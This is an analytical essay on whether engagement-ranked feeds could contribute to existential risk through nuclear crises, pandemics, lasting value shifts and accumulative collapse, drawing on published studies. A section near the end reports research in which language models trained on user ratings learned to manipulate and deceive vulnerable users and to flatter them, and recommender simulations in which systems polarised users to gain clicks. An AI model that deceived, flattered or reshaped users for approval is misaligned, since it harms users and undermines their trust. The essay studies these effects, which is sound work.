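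Social media also carried corrections. *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025), by Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public sources, contrasts two deepfakes. Indian fact-checkers quickly exposed one, in which President Trump seemed to threaten to destroy Pakistan, and it had little effect. The other, in which a Pakistani general seemed to admit losing two aircraft, spread widely before a Community Note appeared on it. The Stanley Center's *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2019), a brief from an earlier conference on the subject, raises the possibility that new technology is empowering people who make crises safer by promoting accuracy. The investigators in the Cuban story could be among them if their pictures exposed a lie that would otherwise have led to war.

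### From public anger to a leader's mistake

O'Loughlin (2020), also in the Hoover book, disputes the second link, from posts to public pressure. *The Impact of the Information Ecosystem on Public Opinion during Nuclear Crises* argues that social media will not substantially change public opinion in a nuclear standoff. He cites a review of 49 field experiments in which political campaigning had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. In his view, people understand a crisis through long-held stories about their own country and its rivals, and social media have mostly revealed divisions that were already there.

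The voting experiments may not tell us much about a night of air strikes, because most voters already know which party they prefer, while few people have a settled opinion about whether Karachi is burning. Leaders may also respond to anger because it has become more visible, even if it hasn't grown. O'Loughlin accepts that platforms designed to arouse emotion could make national stories matter more in how people interpret events. Feeds therefore plausibly increase the pressure on leaders, but the evidence from 2025 doesn't establish that they do. Khan and colleagues write that disinformation contributed to the real escalation, but they didn't measure its effect. Their study also covers falsehoods that appeared after the conflict began on 7 May, so it can't explain why India attacked. Digital Rights Foundation's *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026) connects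 the falsehoods with hardship for people in both countries, which is a serious harm whether or not the falsehoods made nuclear war more likely.

There is at least a good precedent for bad information causing leaders to misjudge a threat. In *Bum Dope, Blowback, and the Bomb*, Lewis (2020) argues that people in power are not immune to bad information, and describes "blowback", in which officials come to believe propaganda meant for others. In the early 1980s Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and then the Soviet Union, believed that the United States was planning a surprise nuclear attack. KGB officers abroad who doubted this did not dare to say so, and an intelligence operation set up to detect the attack produced fabricated reports that confirmed Moscow's fears. This led to the war scare of 1983. The case makes it plausible that feeds could contribute to a similar misjudgement, but it happened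 decades before feeds existed.

Social media played a small part in Lewis's modern example. In 2016 a rumour spread that the United States had moved nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. It began with a question to a former president at a public forum. A newspaper wrote up the exchange, a little-known news site added thinly sourced claims, and Russian state media seized on them. The story then reached outlets in Israel and the United States, partly through Twitter. Lewis suspects that Russian leaders may sincerely believe a related story, that American missile-defence sites in Eastern Europe are a cover for nuclear missiles, though he admits that nobody can know whether Vladimir Putin believes it.

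Leaders also use the platforms themselves. In August 2017, during a crisis with North Korea, President Trump tweeted that military solutions were "locked and loaded". Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke (2020), in *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information*, cite this as a sign that impulsive messages have become part of international crises. They also report two contributors' view that exposure to social media may push leaders to make quick, intuitive judgements and use force prematurely. But ranking had little to do with the tweet's effect abroad, because North Korean officials would have noticed a threat from the American president wherever it appeared in a feed.

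### Would the crisis go nuclear?

The evidence from 2025 supports the final steps least. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and soldiers from India and Pakistan. She concludes that both sides thought they could control the escalation and had little reason to use nuclear weapons first. This confidence made them readier to take risks with conventional weapons. Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* also reports that both governments believe their crises won't reach the nuclear level. That belief could be wrong, and their confidence would then be dangerous.

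McClafferty uses a framework in which the danger depends on how strong the incentives for a first strike are and how well leaders can control events. Feeds could reduce that control by distorting the signals that governments send each other or by leaving less time to decide. A fairly stable crisis would then turn into brinkmanship, the framework's term for a crisis in which the main danger is war by miscalculation. Feeds don't affect the size of an arsenal, which is one source of first-strike incentives.

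The greatest danger is probably from false claims about the other side's intentions. On the night of 12 May, two days after the ceasefire between India and Pakistan, several large accounts posted almost identical claims of a medical emergency caused by a radiation leak in Pakistan. Pakistan's commanders could check such a claim about their own territory in minutes, even if the public could not. They would have found it much harder to check a false report that India was preparing a nuclear strike. Governments have intelligence services and hotlines partly to test such reports. India and Pakistan agreed on their ceasefire over a hotline between senior officers, after diplomacy that involved the United States.

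Some of the lies might have made peace easier. McClafferty lists face-saving stories among the things that have helped India and Pakistan de-escalate. In one fabricated image, India's prime minister directs the Pakistani army chief to sign the ceasefire. An Indian who believed it could accept the ceasefire as a victory. Nobody has tested whether this made any difference, but no measurement shows that falsehoods prolonged the fighting either.

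It therefore remains conjecture that feeds could tip a crisis into nuclear war. For feeds to contribute to existential risk in this way, the war would also have to cause an existential catastrophe. Trinkunas and colleagues say that even a hundred relatively small warheads could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and cools the planet. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention famine and possible extinction. Scientists disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, and even a famine that killed billions would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recovered.

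### Vaccine doubts and a deadlier disease

There is better data on the pandemic path. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, published in *Science* in 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured how reading a story about COVID-19 vaccines changed people's stated willingness to be vaccinated. Their experiments included 18,725 people in total. They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links about vaccines, and combined these predictions with data on how many of about 233 million American Facebook users had seen each link in early 2021.

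Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced willingness to get vaccinated more per view, but few people saw them. Allen and colleagues estimated that flagged stories lowered willingness by only 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged stories that encouraged doubt lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. Many of the unflagged stories were accurate. More than 50 million people saw a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, and its headline left readers to decide whether the vaccine had killed him.

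So researchers have measured exposure, and they have measured an effect on willingness in the laboratory. Applying that effect to Facebook means assuming that people react to a story in their feed much as they do in a survey. The next link, from willingness to vaccination, is plausible but looser, because people do not always do what they say they will. A drop of 2.28 points among 233 million people is

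233 million × 0.0228 ≈ 5.3 million people,

and if 60% of them acted on the change, about 3.2 million fewer would have been vaccinated. Some of those people presumably died as a result, since the vaccines greatly reduced the risk of death, but the study did not count deaths. Its estimate also covers only the stories that put people off, with nothing set against them for stories that encouraged vaccination.

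This is good evidence that what people read on Facebook affected their health, but weaker evidence about the feed's role, because the study did not compare Facebook's ranking with another and a newspaper wrote the most damaging story. Vaccine scares were also powerful before feeds existed. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a now discredited paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. British newspapers and broadcasters gave the idea years of publicity, and MMR uptake among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. That fall is several times larger than the effect Allen and colleagues attribute to Facebook, though it had more than one cause and the two figures measure different things.

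Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote in 2022 that we can hope to respond well to a worse pandemic only if false claims spread far less than they did during COVID-19. But if Allen and colleagues are right, removing every outright falsehood would have prevented very little of the measured damage.

COVID-19 killed around 1% or fewer of the people it infected, so a story about one death after vaccination could seem like a reason to wait. The same story would carry much less weight if the disease were a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible and half of the infected were dying. Fear of a deadly disease can get people vaccinated quickly. In 1947, after a dozen cases of smallpox in New York, the city reported vaccinating more than six million people within about a month.

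Even when a disease is very deadly, however, people may not trust what officials say about it. In 2018 Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed adults in two Congolese cities during an Ebola epidemic that killed about two-thirds of its known victims. A quarter of respondents did not believe the outbreak was real. Feeds can't have been the main reason, since most people in the country were offline. Years of war and bad government had given people reason to distrust officials, though feeds can add to such distrust.

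The size of the effect matters too. If each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, a vaccine that fully blocked infection would stop the disease spreading once the share of people vaccinated passed

1 − 1/R.

For R = 3, that threshold is two-thirds. Unless a population was already very close to it, losing one or two percentage points of coverage would change the number of deaths but not whether the outbreak grew or shrank.

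Refusing a vaccine is also most dangerous to the people who refuse. Suppose a tenth of humanity refused a fully protective vaccine and half of them died. That would be 5% of humanity, a greater loss than in either world war, but the other 95% would be alive to rebuild. To threaten humanity's future, the disease would have to kill vaccinated people too, or stop food and power from reaching them.

Feeds would probably matter most before there was a vaccine, when everything depended on fast isolation and travel limits. If cases double every three days, a delay of twelve days means

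2^(12 ÷ 3) = 16

times as many cases when the response begins. A feed full of claims that the disease was a hoax might cause such a delay. But it might also prevent one. In December 2019 the Chinese doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in an online chat about a disease resembling SARS. Screenshots spread, and the police reprimanded him. Officials were the obstacle in that case, and social media carried the warning.

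So it is conjecture that feeds would make the difference between a contained outbreak and the end of civilisation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also worry that AI could help someone design a pathogen, but their diagram shows this risk as an arrow that runs directly from AI to biological risk, bypassing social media.

### Attention and political agreement

A society might also fail to prepare for preventable dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that a polarised public elects politicians who won't compromise, and that these politicians then can't pass laws to reduce large risks. Feeds could contribute by polarising the public, but experiments on ranking give only weak evidence that they do.

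The next link, from polarisation to inaction, is plausible but far from automatic. In 1997, before feeds existed, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from binding limits or seriously harmed the American economy. Both parties supported a position that made action less likely. In 2022, in a much more hostile Congress, the Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without a single Republican vote. In 2025 the Republicans cut back many of its tax credits. Polarisation may be a bigger obstacle to keeping policies in place than to passing them, and managing a danger over decades requires policies that survive a change of government.

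Agreement can fail for reasons that have little to do with what the public reads. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include corporate lobbying and rivalry between states in their diagram, and they note that those who damage the climate most have often been the ones spreading false claims about it. Some of those campaigns began well before social media.

In 2020, a commenter on Grimes's question raised a different argument, that people could miss a danger because they were looking at something else when it appeared. This could happen even if nobody was misinformed or hated anyone. The argument seems more promising for the defender than the one from polarisation, because a recommender system's function is to choose what people look at.

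It also fits into a broader idea called epistemic security. In *Tackling Threats to Informed Decision-Making in Democratic Societies*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2020) use the term for a society's ability to protect how it produces, shares and judges reliable information. They are especially concerned with crises, when many people must act quickly on the same information. The threats they describe include scarce attention, deliberate deception, closed communities that reject outside evidence and difficulty knowing whom to trust. A society with excellent scientists and honest newspapers could still be insecure in this sense if too few people noticed their warnings in time.

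The evidence on whether feeds divert attention from serious matters is mixed: X's algorithm demoted news organisations, while reshared posts on Facebook helped to keep people informed. Most news coverage ignores existential risks, so people can follow the news without paying attention to those risks.

The link between public attention and government action is plausible but not established. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss distraction, but they blame arms races between states for it, and cite concerns that COVID-19 drew attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation. An emergency can draw attention away from other dangers however feeds are ranked. Governments also sometimes act on dangers that few people are thinking about. In 2005 Congress instructed NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, and public excitement played very little part in that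 decision.

Advanced AI is the hardest case for both arguments, since people disagree about how dangerous it is and the relevant decisions may come soon. But slow legislation has a simpler explanation than the effect of feeds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with the support of some thirty governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives, so governments must choose between acting too early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Even a calm and well-informed public would face this dilemma. The European Union adopted a general law on AI in 2024, although Europeans use much the same platforms as Americans. Feeds also spread the 2023 open letters in which researchers asked for a pause in the largest AI experiments and compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks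 from pandemics and nuclear war.

The argument might be stronger when applied to a small group of people than to the public. A few hundred executives, officials and researchers have great influence over how the world handles advanced AI, and some of them spend a lot of time on social media. If a feed gave them a distorted idea of their rivals' plans, the effect could be serious even if the average user's opinions never changed. Lewis's account of Andropov shows that leaders can be badly misled. But experiments on thousands of ordinary users would not detect such an effect, and researchers probably could not persuade several hundred powerful people to have their feeds randomised.

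## Could feeds permanently damage human values?

The forum commenter who pictured people growing content with shallow lives worried that feeds might change what people want. This is different from disagreement about facts, because people who disagree about facts may still want the right things. A preference shift is a change in a user's wants caused by what a recommender system shows. Bostrom's hopes for the future depend on humanity's values remaining uncorrupted, so a bad enough shift could matter even without a war or pandemic, provided that it lasted.

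### Why changing the user can pay

Suppose a feed shows a user one post, either calm or provoking, in each of ten rounds. The numbers here are invented. She clicks a calm post with probability 0.5 every time. She clicks the first provoking post with probability 0.4, and each provoking post she sees raises the probability for the next one by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.8.

A ranker that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows a calm post. It faces the same choice in every round, so it expects 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks. A ranker that looks ten steps ahead adds up what a run of provoking posts would bring:

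0.40 + 0.45 + 0.50 + 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.80 = 6.2 clicks.

The ranker therefore shows provoking posts from the start. It gets fewer clicks than the other ranker in the first two rounds, matches its total after five, and is ahead from the sixth. It can do this without representing opinions at all, as long as the order of posts affects later clicks and later clicks count towards its score.

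The one-step ranker is not entirely safe either. Feeds routinely test unfamiliar topics, and a trial of three provoking posts would raise the user's probability of clicking the next one to 0.55. Because that is higher than 0.5, the ranker would switch to provoking posts and keep showing them. Its objective does not reward changing her, but the trial would change her by accident, and the ranker would then use that change to get more clicks.

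The arithmetic doesn't show that the change is bad. If we replace "provoking" with "opera", the same numbers describe a woman acquiring a taste she may be glad of for the rest of her life.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a broader version of this argument well known in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He claimed that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by making its users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. Predictability does help such an algorithm. If a user is equally likely to click on either of two topics, the best guess is right half the time, but if she prefers one of them nine times out of ten, the best guess is right 90% of the time.

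Russell's step from making users predictable to making them politically extreme needs more support. Someone who watches only gardening videos is as predictable as any extremist, and it might be easier for a feed to steer people toward gardening. Russell also wrote as if feeds had already changed people in this way, but formal work on the question has relied on simulated users.

### Three simulations

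*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system would discover such a gain. A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, by changing users' interests so that they are easier to predict, or by driving away the users it predicts badly. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Making a system short-sighted is one way to hide the incentive, but a seemingly harmless change to the training can reveal it.

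They showed this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point in the next round. They set the program to count only immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated, and ordinary training almost never led it to. They then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, because this selection favored copies that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

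The result matters for feeds because companies also select rankers. If a company tests several versions for a month and keeps the one that most increases time spent, it may favour a version that changes its users, even if each version optimises only one step ahead.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where reading about a topic always increased a user's interest in it and satisfied users came back more often. Selection made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate, so tests on a weak system would not have revealed it. One remedy that worked in the simple games was to move each program between copies of its environment so that it could not profit from its own investments. This remedy did not work well on the news site.

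Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) defined the problem more exactly in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender exploits "user tampering" when it has learned to make a recommendation that it would not have learned if recommendations did not affect people's preferences. They argue that almost any recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement could learn to do this, though it might not.

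One simulation had five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each saw 30 posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user at first clicked 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

The system learned a three-stage strategy. It first identified which side a user was on. It then showed mostly posts from the other side, which got few clicks but strengthened the user's loyalty to their own side. In the second half of the session, it showed posts the user agreed with to get clicks. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, and on partisan users who were not in its training. It did not use the strategy on the centrist user, because nothing it showed could polarise them.

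Some experiments support the assumption that opposing posts harden people's views. But when researchers cut Facebook users' exposure to like-minded sources in 2020, they found no measurable effect on attitudes, so the real effect may be much weaker than the simulated one.

Tampering also brought little extra reward. A crude rule that recommended posts at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source produced about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the tampering strategy even though a harmless one was available. It is also mildly reassuring, since a company in that simulated world could have given up tampering with almost no loss of reward.

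In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to detect harmful shifts in users' preferences before a ranker reaches the public. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how people's preferences would develop under a different ranker. They also tried penalising rankers that changed those preferences too much.

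The test used simulated users whose tastes drifted towards the content they expected to see. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly than others, so a ranker could gain by moving everyone towards those tastes. The table gives average total scores, with each item valued by the user's tastes at the time (first column of figures), her original tastes (second), and the tastes she would have developed from a random feed (third).

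| Ranker | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon ranker got the most engagement by giving people things their earlier selves would not have valued at all. The one-step ranker moved people in the same direction, though less far. The penalty worked, but it cut the long-horizon ranker's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss. Kuaishou would probably disagree, because it treats far smaller changes in time spent as important.

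### Simulated users and real ones

All three teams built their simulations so that a recommender could gain by changing its users. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary learning algorithms will find such a gain if one exists, but not that one exists on YouTube or TikTok or is large enough to matter. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

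The experiment on X, in which some users' political opinions changed, comes closest to showing a preference shift in a real feed. But it gives no reason to think that X's ranker promoted political activists because this would increase engagement later. Activists' posts may have attracted more engagement at the time.

In the long term, it matters a great deal whether a system changes a user by accident or because doing so helps it meet its objective, though the user may not care. An accidental shift depends on what happens to be popular and may reverse when fashions change. If the shift helps the system meet its objective, the system will keep pushing people the same way and will probably get better at it as its designers improve it.

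A platform could test Russell's claim by randomly assigning users to rankers that differ only in how far ahead they optimize. After several months, it would show everyone the same randomly selected posts. If users' choices were more predictable the longer their ranker's horizon had been, that would be good evidence for the claim. Companies presumably compare such rankers anyway before adopting one, so only the random posts at the end would be new.

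### Chatbots that seek approval

A chatbot trained on users' ratings can go wrong in a similar way, with a thumbs-up taking the place of a click. In a paper presented in 2025, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate and deceive them to win approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to pick them out and treated everyone else normally, so a company that looked only at its average user would miss the manipulation.

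Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when the user described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A chatbot trained on those ratings would learn to give flattering advice, which would slightly harm its users' relationships.

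These effects followed brief exchanges and may not last. Companies can also reverse the training, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a slower process that might be harder to reverse. Chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat them with an air of authority, and then learn from people whose beliefs they have reinforced. In the researchers' mathematical model, each user gathers evidence about some question and also consults a chatbot that has learned from all the users. Users treat the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The group almost certainly never settles on the truth if

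number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot > 1.

With 100 users and both levels of trust at 0.1, the product of the three numbers is exactly 1, and any more trust would make the group falsely certain. Above this threshold, recycled evidence multiplies with every round and eventually outweighs fresh evidence, which arrives at a steady rate.

Having hundreds of millions of users may not be enough to meet the condition, because the chatbot would probably trust each user less as their number grew. If it divided a total weight of 1 equally among them, the product would equal a user's trust in the chatbot, and lock-in would require people to trust it more than themselves. In the model, users also never learn that the chatbot is repeating their own views back to them.

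Qiu and colleagues then had 100 copies of a small language model discuss four controversial topics and defer to an "authority" that summarised the group's views. The group ended up near one extreme on every topic. This is weak evidence about people, because the participants were programs instructed to trust the authority.

The researchers also measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages across about 840,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also tended to turn downwards when a new version arrived, which fits the hypothesis. But when the researchers followed the heaviest users individually and allowed for other influences, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant fall. The messages also show which topics people raised rather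 than what they believed about them, and two people who both ask about abortion may disagree completely about it. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

The lock-in hypothesis fits chatbots better than feeds. A chatbot's training mostly combines what it learns from all its users, whereas a feed gives each user different posts. Harris complains that everyone now lives in a private world, but humanity's values could become locked in only if nearly everyone lived in the same one or a few people controlled the rest. Feeds that split society into hostile groups make agreement harder, but they also preserve alternatives to the dominant view. Polarisation and global lock-in are therefore partly opposing dangers, and someone who fears both should explain how the first would lead to the second.

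### Consent and closed minds

The forum comment about shallow lives, in *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, offers one explanation. The commenter thought that lesser versions of people might suit a state, an elite or an AI, and that people might "consent" to the change. A fraudster uses a plausible story instead of force, so the police can say that the victim handed over the money freely. The commenter thought an algorithm might deceive the whole human race in the same way.

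The commenter also doubted that people who go along with a social change have really chosen it. A few people want the change and a few refuse it, but most follow whatever seems to be becoming popular, so a society could accept something that only a small minority had thought about. In the comment's more extreme scenarios, algorithms persuade people to alter their genes until they need little upkeep and pose no political threat. The commenter thought it more likely that people would live pleasantly in virtual reality, unable to want anything else.

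Fraud victims, however, usually find out, and their regret helps show others that they were deceived. In the commenter's scenario nobody ever finds out, which would make the deception worse but also hard to distinguish from a society changing its mind. The hardest change to reverse in the story is to human genes, which feeds can't alter. Another participant in the thread was more sceptical about persuasion itself and recommended a book by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which argues that people are less gullible than many suppose.

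In *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, Lamerton suggests how bad ideas could last without anyone intending it. Some ideologies discourage criticism, which protects them. A feed that shows people more of whatever they engage with may have the same effect, by promoting the ideology's most exciting claims and burying the objections. Believers would eventually lose touch with what the other side thinks.

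Lamerton concedes that the evidence on polarisation is inconclusive, and the Facebook and Twitter studies suggest that most people's feeds are less closed than they would have to be for the argument to hold. People who see only the worst of the other side may well become more stubborn, but that is different from never encountering an objection. Lamerton also defines lock-in as a feature of the world staying stable "for a long time", which can be far short of permanent.

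### What could undo the damage

Even a severe shift in values would be hard to make permanent, because people die and their children don't inherit their opinions intact. If each generation passed on nine-tenths of a distortion, about 35% of it would be left after ten generations and about 0.5% after fifty, or roughly 1,250 years, which is brief on Bostrom's timescale. The distortion would last only if something renewed it in every generation. Feeds might do so, because children now start using them before their values have settled. But the feeds would have to keep pushing values in the same direction for all that time, and Facebook's weight on reshares lasted less than three years.

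Users can also move to rival platforms. MySpace was the largest social network in the world in 2006 and lost most of its users within a few years. Competition is a reasonable safeguard against one owner's politics, since another owner may have different ones, but it does little about traits that all engagement-ranked feeds encourage, such as impatience or a taste for outrage. A rival that ranked posts differently would have to attract people whose tastes the older feeds had already shaped.

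Governments can require changes that competition doesn't produce. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, describes the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to society and to offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. Machidon objects that such rules mostly demand transparency and risk assessments and let platforms keep pursuing engagement. This is a fair criticism, but legislatures can strengthen the rules later. Regulation can also be dangerous. Lamerton warns against remedies that suppress criticism or put one authority in charge of content, since these could help lock in a bad idea.

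All of this depends on people still wanting to undo the damage, and at present many do. In a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube videos that volunteers regretted watching, and Machidon notes that a disproportionate share came from recommendations. People who volunteer to report regrets are not typical users, but both findings suggest that feeds can take up people's time without replacing the standards by which they judge how they spent it.

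If such complaints disappeared, it would be hard to tell whether feeds had improved or people had forgotten what they had wanted.

### When temporary values become permanent

New technology might remove these obstacles. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that history has been so changeable partly because nobody could control the future. Rulers died, their successors had other values, and founders could not rely on institutions to carry out their wishes after they died. He compares history so far to a spinning roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball settles. Future rulers might escape these limits. They could live indefinitely, perhaps as digital minds, and design a next generation that shared their values. They could also have an advanced AI enforce a constitution, and keep copies of the original AI to check that later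 versions had not drifted from it.

People might also make their own beliefs unchangeable. A religious zealot could choose to become unable to doubt, and a party loyalist could make their loyalty permanent. This would be a much deeper change than any feed has produced, since a person who has spent ten years watching angry videos can still change their mind.

MacAskill looks for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, that last for a large part of civilisation's future, and that change the future's value in a predictable direction. Feeds meet the first condition, because engineers could have chosen different ranking weights. They could meet the second only if they influenced people's values just before a technology of the kind he describes fixed those values in place. For example, if a dominant power adopted an AI-enforced constitution in 2040, it would preserve the drafters'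 values even if those values might otherwise have faded by 2100.

This seems to be the best argument that a temporary preference shift could do permanent damage, but the feed would be only one of many influences on whoever holds power at the critical moment. The drafters' education, religion and self-interest might all matter more. If only a few people held that power, a small change in the average user's values might not matter. The third condition would also remain unmet unless someone could show that the feed had made the values of those in power worse.

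### Corrupted or only changed?

To show that feeds could permanently damage human values, we would need a way to distinguish corrupted values from values that have merely changed. A person's original preferences are a poor standard. Many people three centuries ago would have been appalled by religious toleration or votes for women, and a penalty for moving people away from their original values would have counted accepting either as damage. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If someone develops an interest in politics for her own reasons, a feed tied to an old model of her tastes would keep hiding political news from her.

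Carroll and colleagues try to allow for natural change by comparing people with how they would have changed under a random feed. This is more reasonable, but a random selection of videos is not a neutral influence either. Their method flags unusual shifts, but someone must still investigate them and decide which are bad.

Another approach is to look at how the change came about. Krueger and colleagues note that we don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's preferences. One test would be to tell a user which posts a ranker had chosen because they would make her easier to engage, then ask whether she still endorsed her new opinions. If she rejected them, that would be good evidence of manipulation. If she stood by them, that would be weaker evidence against it, since she might be relying on her new opinions to judge those same opinions.

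It may be more useful to ask whether people can still reconsider their values. The forum commenter proposed protecting each person's ability to make their own decisions, because nobody can say in advance what human wellbeing consists of. On this view, the worst thing a feed could do is weaken people's ability to notice and correct their mistakes, whatever opinions it leaves them with. Machidon cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling", which suggests that people who let software choose for them may get worse at moral judgement, much as craftsmen lost their skills when machines took over their work. Researchers could test for this more easily than for whether someone's values are correct. For example, they could measure whether people who have used a feed for several months are less willing to hear an objection or less able to state an opponent's view fairly. The simulations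 of preference shift can't detect this loss because they measure only what users choose.

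## Can gradual social damage add up to an existential catastrophe, and how could its share be measured?

Nuclear war, a pandemic and a lasting change in values are separate routes by which feeds might contribute to a catastrophe. In *The Social Dilemma*, Jaron Lanier forecast several failures that would each be survivable but together irreversible, but he gave no mechanism. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also co-wrote the study of user tampering, has since proposed one for AI in general in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

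Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, advanced AI causes a sudden, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as the paperclip maker would. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a significant total.

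The contrast between her hypothesis and the decisive view is less sharp than she suggests. She takes Toby Ord as a representative of the decisive view because he wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". But her own hypothesis ends with a trigger, which Ord could call the decisive moment, and he lists "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" among the threats in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Bostrom's definition doesn't require suddenness either. The disagreement is mainly about where to look for the causes.

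### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the perfect storm MISTER. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, fake videos and tailored propaganda have damaged public debate so badly that people can barely reason together. AI assistants built into recommender systems constantly pressure each user and adjust to how that user responds. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. People can no longer tell genuine messages from forged ones. Governments watch everyone, so citizens censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

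Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that they hinder efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as conditions change. Governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

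In this scenario, feeds help create the distrust, but the attack on the grids and the job losses don't depend on them. The distrust does most of its damage after the power fails, by slowing repairs. Kasirzadeh relies partly on her simulations with Evans for the claim that recommenders could manipulate people so persistently.

The last step is the weakest. Kasirzadeh writes that recovery would be extremely challenging and that the potential for irreversible collapse is "a stark reality", but she doesn't say what would stop the survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries.

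### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The scenario separates the attack that starts a disaster from the weakness that makes the attack so damaging. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, had already built a scheme around this distinction, which they took from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger. A vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard that threatens a city only if the city's buildings would collapse in it (vulnerability) and the city stands in an earthquake zone (exposure).

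Liu and colleagues think that researchers have concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected vulnerability and exposure. They argue that a fairly minor shock could destroy a society that was already fragile enough, and they call such slow, complicated paths to ruin "boring apocalypses". The idea has spread beyond philosophy. *What could go wrong?*, a post on a blog about societal collapse, describes a 2023 report for which the United Nations disaster-risk office surveyed experts on 302 hazards. The report identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

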